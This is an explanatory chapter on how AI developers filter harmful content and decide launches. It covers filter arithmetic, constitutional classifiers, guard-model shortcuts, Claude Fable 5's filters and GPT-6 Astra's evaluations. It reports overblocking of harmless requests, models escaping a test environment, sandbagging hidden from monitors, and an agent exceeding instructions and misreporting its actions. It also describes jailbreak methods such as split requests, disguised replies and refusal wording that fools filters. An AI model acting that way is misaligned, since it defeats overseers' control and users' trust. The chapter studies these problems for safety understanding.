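To build a filter, a developer writes a policy defining harmful content, labels examples by that policy, trains a model to give harmful examples high scores, and chooses the score above which the filter blocks content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation model, which it ran alongside ChatGPT from the launch.

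OpenAI's policy had five broad categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some had levels of severity. Under hateful content, for example, calls for violence ranked above derogatory stereotypes. The policy allowed people to quote a hateful remark in order to comment on it. The model gave each text eight scores, one for each broad category and one for each of the three most severe subcategories.

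The people who labelled the examples relied on their own judgement when their instructions were vague, and the inconsistent labels interfered with the model's training. OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases and made the instructions more specific. Its auditors checked small samples that were likely to contain harmful text. Agreement with the auditors across all messages would have been a poor measure of the labellers' work, because almost every message is harmless and someone who labelled everything harmless would nearly always agree.

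Harmful examples were hard to find. In a sample of users' prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017%, or about one in 6,000, involved hateful threats. OpenAI used active learning, in which people use the current version of the filter to help choose what to label next. OpenAI selected some messages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the filter's classification was least certain. In one experiment, about 40% of the messages chosen through active learning were harmful, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For the rarest categories, OpenAI also used a language model to write artificial examples.

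Only about 5% of the filter's training examples were in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested it on non-English text. Such a filter is likely to make mistakes like the one over the Brazilian time clock, although that company may have used a later version of the filter.

### How many blocks are correct

When harmful messages are rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. Let p be the share of messages that are harmful, r the detection rate (the share of harmful messages that the filter blocks) and f the false positive rate (the share of harmless messages that it blocks). Then:

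share of blocked messages that are harmful = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. A filter with a 95% detection rate blocks 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages and misses 50. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it also blocks 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only 16% of the messages it blocks are harmful.

The table shows how the result changes with each quantity, again for a million messages. The last two rows use the shares that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm and hateful threats, but the error rates are invented.

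| Harmful share | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.5% | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 0.04% | 95% | 0.05% | 380 | 500 | 43% |
| 0.017% | 95% | 0.05% | 162 | 500 | 24% |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% stops 40 more harmful messages but hardly changes the share of blocks that are correct. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% raises that share from 16% to 66%. A developer who closed accounts after a single block would mostly punish innocent people in every row except the third. Sending a blocked message to a weaker model is a milder response, which suits a filter that is often wrong.

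The same filter's blocks are much more likely to be correct where harmful messages are more common. If 10% of the messages were harmful, about 95% of its blocks would be correct even with a false positive rate of 0.5%. A developer can use this by running a lightweight check on all messages and a more careful one only on those that look suspicious.

### Filters trained from written rules

Real examples of people asking for help with chemical or biological weapons are scarce, and collecting them is risky. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generated its examples from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to Anthropic's post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The rules also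 permit subjects such as school chemistry and common medicines. Without the permitted categories, the filter would block too much.

A language model with no refusal training wrote requests and replies for every category on the list. Software then translated and paraphrased them, and rewrote some to resemble known jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic also added harmless requests that contractors had collected. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples, which is much faster than waiting for real ones.

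Anthropic trained one filter for requests and another for replies. Unlike OpenAI's moderation model, the reply filter estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the software can stop a reply mid-sentence. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives to rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer conversations.

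The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions, so a trick that works once is less useful. The researchers offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their reports contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

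This prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for use in a product. An improved version used smaller filter models, a longer list of permitted subjects and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In a test with synthetic attacks, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

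The 86% comes from a selected set of attacks, so it does not show that most attacks get past a model's own refusals. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed to produce harmful replies from a model without refusal training, and they had designed some of the attacks to beat filters. The increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. A similar version of the filters that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, so wider coverage probably blocks more harmless requests.

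A small average increase in refusals can also mean many more refusals for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives increased more for questions about chemistry. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and all the extra refusals occurred in them, an average increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean that the chatbot refused a further 38% of chemistry conversations. The real figure is unlikely to be so extreme, but a chemistry student could find the filter far more of a nuisance than the average user would.

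In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the filters for a week, this time with eight questions. Nobody got past the filters on all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that an automatic grader had given participants instant feedback, which a real attacker would lack, and that the company had not updated the filters during the week.

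Filters can also fail because of ordinary software errors. In the earlier contest, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but a bug in the surrounding software had kept sending up to 128 tokens to the user after the filter flagged the reply.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

By January 2026, Anthropic had found that attackers could get past this design by splitting a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or by getting the model to disguise its reply so that it looked innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses these weaknesses with a filter that reads the reply together with the request. Disguising replies also makes the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the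 two suggests that attackers may find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

Reading whole exchanges raised the cost of filtering by half. To reduce it, Cunningham and colleagues used two stages. They replaced the cheap first check with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the chatbot computes anyway as it writes. The probe adds almost no cost and checks every exchange. It passed about 5.5% of them to a separate filter model, and the system combined the two raw scores:

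final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

The probe and the filter model make different mistakes, so the combination did better than either alone. Because the probe only passes exchanges on to the filter model, it can flag harmless ones fairly often without annoying users. It also makes the filter model's job easier by raising the share of harmful exchanges among those it checks. If 0.1% of all exchanges were harmful and the probe passed on every harmful one, about 1.8% of the exchanges reaching the filter model would be harmful.

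The table compares the designs and lists their costs relative to that of separate request and reply filters. Here, a serious weakness means an attack that produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
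| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1%, down from 23.7% for the original filters.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the original system's, but that comparison uses the uncertain 0.38% figure from the year before. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new system reduced refusals by about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one. All these rates include any harmful requests that the filters were right to block, so the false positive rates may be lower.

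There is also little evidence that the final design is the hardest to break. Testers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts, and five in 569,000 attempts on the design with a small filter and a larger one. If both designs were equally strong, testers would still find one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the previous design either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

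### Shortcuts in filter models

A filter learns whatever distinguishes the harmful examples from the harmless ones in its training data, including accidental differences introduced by data collection. Early versions of OpenAI's moderation model gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of the hateful examples were short tweets. They also scored the phrase "black women" as hateful on its own.

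To correct this, OpenAI generated sentences that applied the same insult to groups of people and to objects such as a black blanket. The filter had to learn that neither the insult nor the name of a group alone made a sentence hateful. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised one measure of its accuracy on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Markov and colleagues could not remove the bias completely. The word "gay", for instance, could still raise a text's hate score, and such false positives affect the people a hate filter is supposed to protect.

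Shortcuts can also let harmful replies through. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined how filters judge replies that contain a refusal. Developers often build training sets by having a safety-trained model write the harmless replies to dangerous requests and a model without safety training write the harmful ones, so most of the harmless replies are refusals. In one widely used set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "harmless". A filter can therefore learn to treat refusal wording as proof that a reply is safe. But a reply can begin like a refusal and then help anyway, as Qwen's reply about a chemical agent did in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests.

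Feng and colleagues tested nine filters by adding a short refusal to harmful replies and leaving everything else unchanged. The table shows results for five of the filters on one test, as percentages of all the harmful replies. A reply counts as lost if the filter caught the original but missed it when at least one of three refusals was added.

| Filter | Caught at first | Lost after adding a refusal | Lost after adding another sentence |
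|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful replies it had previously caught once refusal text was added. Adding other sentences had almost no effect on it, so the extra text alone does not explain the failures. A more complete refusal also had a stronger effect than a fragment.

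The two Nemotron filters were much less vulnerable. Their training data included 5,200 additional safe replies of many kinds, such as explanations of the danger and offers of other help. This supports the idea that the training data caused the shortcut, although the filters also differ in other ways. Smaller filters were usually more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, which is a problem for developers who choose small filters to save money.

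The researchers weakened the shortcut without retraining the filters, by suppressing a small number of internal components associated with it. In seven filters, this cut the average share of lost replies from 16.4% to 3.4% and left ordinary detection almost unchanged. The results show that a filter can score well on an ordinary test and still have an easily exploited weakness. All nine filters were models that anyone can download, so the study doesn't measure how common the problem is in the private filters around leading chatbots.

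### The filters around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied heavily on filters when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had previously restricted models of this strength to a small group of organisations. Anthropic now placed filters around the public version for three areas:

- cybersecurity, including many tasks that could form part of an attack
- biology and chemistry, where the filters caught most requests
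- distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model

Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was much better for the user than a refusal. This fallback makes each false positive less disruptive, so a developer can tolerate more of them.

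Anthropic's figure is that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is hard to compare with the 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, which is a share of individual requests. If every message had a 0.25% chance of triggering a filter, about 5% of 20-message sessions would contain at least one trigger. In reality, triggers would cluster among people who work in the filtered subjects.

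The filters did well against attacks in Anthropic's tests before the launch. Outside testers, who were offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 also complied with none of another outside tester's harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

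Users complained almost immediately that the filters blocked harmless requests. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes a security professional who said the filters blocked "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, who works at a security start-up, complained that asking for secure code was enough to get the weaker model. In remarks to TechCrunch, repeated by AIChief, he guessed that the filter was "keyword based", but he also called the problem understandable so soon after the launch. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that even a greeting had triggered the safeguards.

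These complaints, like the early reports about ChatGPT's refusals, do not establish how common the errors were, but they are consistent with Anthropic's warning that it had set the filters cautiously. Suiche's guess about keywords is hard to check from outside the company. Anthropic describes the filters as AI systems, but a trained filter that associates security vocabulary with attacks can behave much like a list of keywords. The error in Suiche's example is particularly unfortunate because secure code makes attacks harder.

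The filters were cautious but could still be bypassed. CyberScoop reports that the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon and another researcher claimed to have bypassed its safeguards within days, and that Anthropic then shut the model off for everyone. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned around the start of July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the filter blocks new techniques.

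### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that did not notify users when it was applied. Anthropic disclosed it in the model's system card, a 319-page document on its abilities, tests and safeguards. If a request was about developing the most advanced language models, such as designing pretraining software, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal processing. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

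Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons for a technical limit. The company said recent models could speed up the development of their successors. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. By 11 June, Anthropic had told WIRED that it would make the safeguard visible, and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting these requests altogether.

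One reason to hide a filter is that attackers can see from a visible notice that a wording has failed, and can keep changing it until the notice disappears. The developer can make this harder by also blocking requests that merely resemble harmful ones, but this catches more harmless requests. A hidden filter gives attackers less feedback, so it can be narrower. Anthropic's remark that instant grading helped the participants in its 2025 demonstration supports this reasoning.

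Fable's own figures are weaker support. The hidden safeguard was expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, while the visible ones triggered in up to 5% of sessions. These rates are hard to compare because traffic and sessions are different units, and because far fewer people build advanced language models than ask about biology.

Hiding the filter makes each false positive more harmful. Someone who sees a notice can reword the request, complain or use another tool. A researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend days on faulty code or abandon a good idea. The developer also hears about fewer mistakes, which makes the filter harder to improve. Users who know about hidden limits have reason to doubt any poor answer, even if the limits affect very few requests. A determined attacker could still detect the limits by comparing Fable's answers with another model's.

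A developer can also make probing harder without hiding the filter, by looking for accounts that trigger it repeatedly. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. Business customers had to accept this loss of privacy.

Better training can also narrow a visible filter. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable could then help users with more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

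The 85% figure covers all such requests, whether or not the filter was right to flag them. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no detection rate. In the worked example with a 0.5% false positive rate, 84% of the blocked messages were harmless, so a cut this large need not let many more harmful requests through.

Some harmless requests remain hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Fable 5 therefore continued to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic planned to vet professional biologists and give them separate access.

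## Deciding to launch, hold back or withdraw a chatbot

Anthropic chose to launch Claude Fable 5 with very broad biology filters instead of delaying it. Any developer whose safeguards lag behind its model must similarly choose between launching anyway, opening the model to fewer people, and waiting. Some developers publish rules that link this choice to test results.

### From a test result to a decision

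OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies these thresholds to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

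- find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal

Nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a weapon, so OpenAI uses substitute tests. One is a set of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The pass mark is 31%, roughly the score that four out of five experts do not beat. Astra scored 56%.

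Refusal training makes such tests harder to interpret. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra got 38 right (63%), below the pass mark of 80%. But it declined many of the others, and someone who got past its refusals might have received correct answers. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which was 90% on this test. That is an upper limit, since Astra would probably have got some of the questions it refused wrong. Astra passed three of the four biology tests on this basis, and OpenAI treated it as High.

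The next step is to test the safeguards. Testing the model without the filters shows how much protection would remain if they failed, and testing it with the filters on shows what an attacker would face in the product. OpenAI then brings in outside testers, who have less of a stake in a launch but depend on the company for access to the model and time to test it.

OpenAI's staff put the results in a safeguards report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. A threshold determines when OpenAI needs stronger safeguards, but the leaders decide whether those safeguards are good enough, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" gives them a lot of discretion.

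Governments can also influence a launch. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

### Learning from use

No set of tests covers everything users will do. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it favours "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing models in steps, watching how people use them and correcting the faults that appear.

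Simple arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose a serious fault occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations. The probability that a developer misses it in 10,000 test conversations is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

If the public then has a million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times on the first day.

The main objection rests on the same arithmetic. Those ten conversations involve real people, who may not know that they are helping to test a product. Some of the people harmed may not be users. After the 2022 preview of ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's moderators had to deal with a flood of wrong answers, although they had not chosen to take part in the preview. The developer gets both the revenue and the information about faults.

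The need to learn from public use is also a poor excuse for missing a fault that testers could have found. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw the update within days after users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because it had no launch test for flattery and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Public use did reveal how serious the problem was, but OpenAI already had a warning and could have written a test for flattery before the launch.

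A developer can find some faults in a model when its own staff use it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a new model after incidents in which the model worked around safety controls, and that it had then built new tests from those incidents.

However, keeping a model inside the company does not always protect outsiders. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reports that in the summer of 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

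The case for iterative deployment therefore depends on the kind of fault. It is fairly strong for Fable 5's false positives, because the users who complained had mostly lost time and Anthropic could retrain the filter. It is much weaker where one failure could kill someone or reveal a dangerous method that could not be made secret again.

### GPT-6 Astra: a delay, then limited access

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its coming model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had already slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned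 training run.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models in training. Automated systems now look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they should stop the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the models.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's experts had told Astra to attack a widely used browser, without suggesting any approaches. After 29 hours Astra had an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also broke into the core of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

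An outside security company, Irregular, got less alarming results than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difference from OpenAI's results may come from the choice of targets or from how much time and computing power the model had. OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards based on its own results, which was the cautious choice.

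The table compares the two models on some of the safeguard and behaviour tests in OpenAI's system card. The figures are the percentage of cases in which each model failed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Helped with a forbidden cyber request after a jailbreak | 41.0 | 8.5 |
| Tried to get round an access warning | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked the test's own infrastructure instead of doing the task | 55.4 | 0 |
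| Caused unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Obeyed hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0 | 8.5 |

Only the last row includes OpenAI's additional safeguards against attack. Astra did better on every test, but the jailbreak comparison exaggerates the improvement because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The zero comes from one kind of test with two planted targets, and OpenAI warns that this result does not show how Astra would behave elsewhere.

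Four private companies also tried to jailbreak the complete system and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. That result alone would have been misleading, because OpenAI's own automated search, which had access to the model's reasoning and the details of the safeguards, did find new jailbreaks. The company added protections against those jailbreaks.

A more basic problem is that Astra may recognise when it is being tested. In simulated coding tasks, its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

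A launch threshold is useful only if the test measures what the model can do. Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that the system card for Astra describes a model researchers can't understand or confidently control. OpenAI answers that most of the findings behind this criticism come from tests in which it told the model to evade detection. In one test, though, researchers told Astra to carry out an attack but didn't tell it to hide the attack, and it wrote down less of its reasoning merely because the prompt mentioned a monitor. A second monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack.

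The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found that Astra had become much better at controlling its written reasoning and at solving problems without it. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It also did not test whether the model actually evaded monitors, and that question was still open when OpenAI launched Astra.

The launch began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI planned to admit all paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "over the coming days", according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). That would leave early users very little time to find rare faults.

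The restriction on Astra's cyber abilities matters more. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw under the standard safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. Defenders use such demonstrations to show that a flaw is real and needs urgent repair, but attackers could use them to break in. Security workers outside the programme therefore lose nearly all of this help. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and initially gave advanced access only to a small group of testers.

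The biology safeguards also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Astra was therefore safer but more frustrating for biologists, although OpenAI reports improvement on both measures across its broader tests.

OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task if Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep. It runs while the model is working, so some damage can happen before it intervenes. It may also interrupt legitimate work, particularly long tasks.

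### GPT-6.1 Astra: an upgrade that OpenAI shelved

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected it to be much better at working without human help.

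On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed its decision to hold back the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In safety tests, it could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

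Persistence is useful unless an obstacle is there for a good reason. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report, and the agent finds it has no permission to open one of the files. Many obstacles are trivial, so a model that gives up too easily is not much use, but one that never gives up may use a colleague's password. If it then reports only that it has updated the file, the user has no reason to check.

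A filter for dangerous requests would do little here, because the request is harmless. Monitoring might stop some of the bad actions, but OpenAI had written before Astra's launch that monitoring cannot replace a well-behaved model. The published thresholds would not have settled the matter either, since they concern what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 fell short on staying within its instructions. In August OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence on this point and extend its framework accordingly.

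The decision shows that test results can stop a launch at a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead. But it was easier than withholding a first product, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. The timing was also convenient. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while the industry was under pressure over the misuse of its models. The safety concerns may still have been sincere, but one cancelled upgrade is limited evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had more to lose by waiting.

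### Grok in July 2025

Launch tests also cannot cover changes a developer makes afterwards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok as an account on the social network X. When people mention the account in a discussion, Grok replies in public. It reads the posts it is replying to, so strangers supply part of its input.

On the night of 7 July 2025 xAI changed the software that prepares the input for its chatbot, Grok, but not the language model itself. According to the explanation xAI published on 12 July, the change accidentally restored old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The company wrote that for about 16 hours extremist posts could influence Grok's replies.

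Grok posted praise for Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. On 8 July xAI began deleting the posts and stopped Grok's account from replying in text. xAI later removed the old instructions and published the new system prompt. The rest of the service stayed open, and xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July.

xAI's explanation is plausible. Relevant web pages can weaken a model's refusals even when they argue against the harmful behaviour, as Nawal and colleagues found, and here the system prompt also told the model to match what it read. But the explanation is the company's own, and it may be incomplete. A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. It removed that line on 8 July too. Two similar changes overlapped, so outsiders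 cannot tell how much each contributed.

A system prompt is easy to change, which helped xAI correct the fault within a day. That ease also meant that a small edit could undo much of the model's safety training in front of a large audience. A developer can reduce this risk by repeating its safety tests after every change to the prompt and trying the change on a few accounts first.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

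Public authorities have sometimes judged launch safeguards by different standards. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. It also noted that ChatGPT could give false information about people.

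OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an emergency order in March. It restored the service on 28 April after adding clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a question about users' age. These changes allowed ChatGPT to operate while the investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the law continued.

In December 2024, the Garante concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users and had lacked proper age checks. It fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, leaving the courts to decide on both the findings and the fine.

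OpenAI's limits on the first ChatGPT did little to address these objections. A knowledge cutoff does not make it lawful to collect the older data, and a filter for violent text does not identify a 12-year-old user. Most of the changes the Garante wanted were to the sign-up page, the privacy notice and the company's records, not to the model.

### Court cases over replies to suicidal users

Courts have had to consider what duty companies have to chatbot users in danger. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company's service, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that the company had released a product unsafe for children and had failed to protect her son when he talked about suicide.

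In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. The ruling did not decide whether the product had caused the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so the case produced no verdict on the safeguards.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him harmful information over several months. They also allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to about a week to launch before a competitor. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

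OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had got round its safeguards, and that his use had broken its terms. Seven more lawsuits over suicides and other psychological harm followed in California that month. The complaints and OpenAI's reply are each side's claims, not findings.

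On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training weakened. A test that scores single replies would not detect this. The GPT-6 Astra tests include long simulated conversations about self-harm that change with the model's answers. They also include a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

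If the complaint's count of flagged messages is right, it also points to a fault that better detection would not fix. A filter reduces harm only if something useful happens after it flags a message. Blocking the reply may be enough when someone asks how to make a weapon, but an error message may leave a suicidal teenager worse off than a careful answer and a crisis line number would.

### The EU's code of practice

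The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an official list of launch safeguards. It is voluntary, and it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, those that might cause harm on a large scale. The measures it lists as examples include:

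- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out
- training the model to refuse certain requests
- opening access in stages, for example to vetted users first

The list includes most of the deliberate safeguards that developers already use, but does not prescribe a particular filter or a maximum error rate. Developers must define in advance what level of risk they will accept, explain why a model falls within it, and give the EU's AI Office a report when they put the model on the market. They should normally use independent evaluators, and must report serious incidents after the launch.

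This leaves developers with much of the judgement that OpenAI's framework gives its leaders, but they have to justify it to someone outside the company. The code also covers more kinds of danger than the three abilities for which OpenAI set thresholds for Astra. One of the additional dangers is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes as strategically distorting people's behaviour, for instance through election interference.

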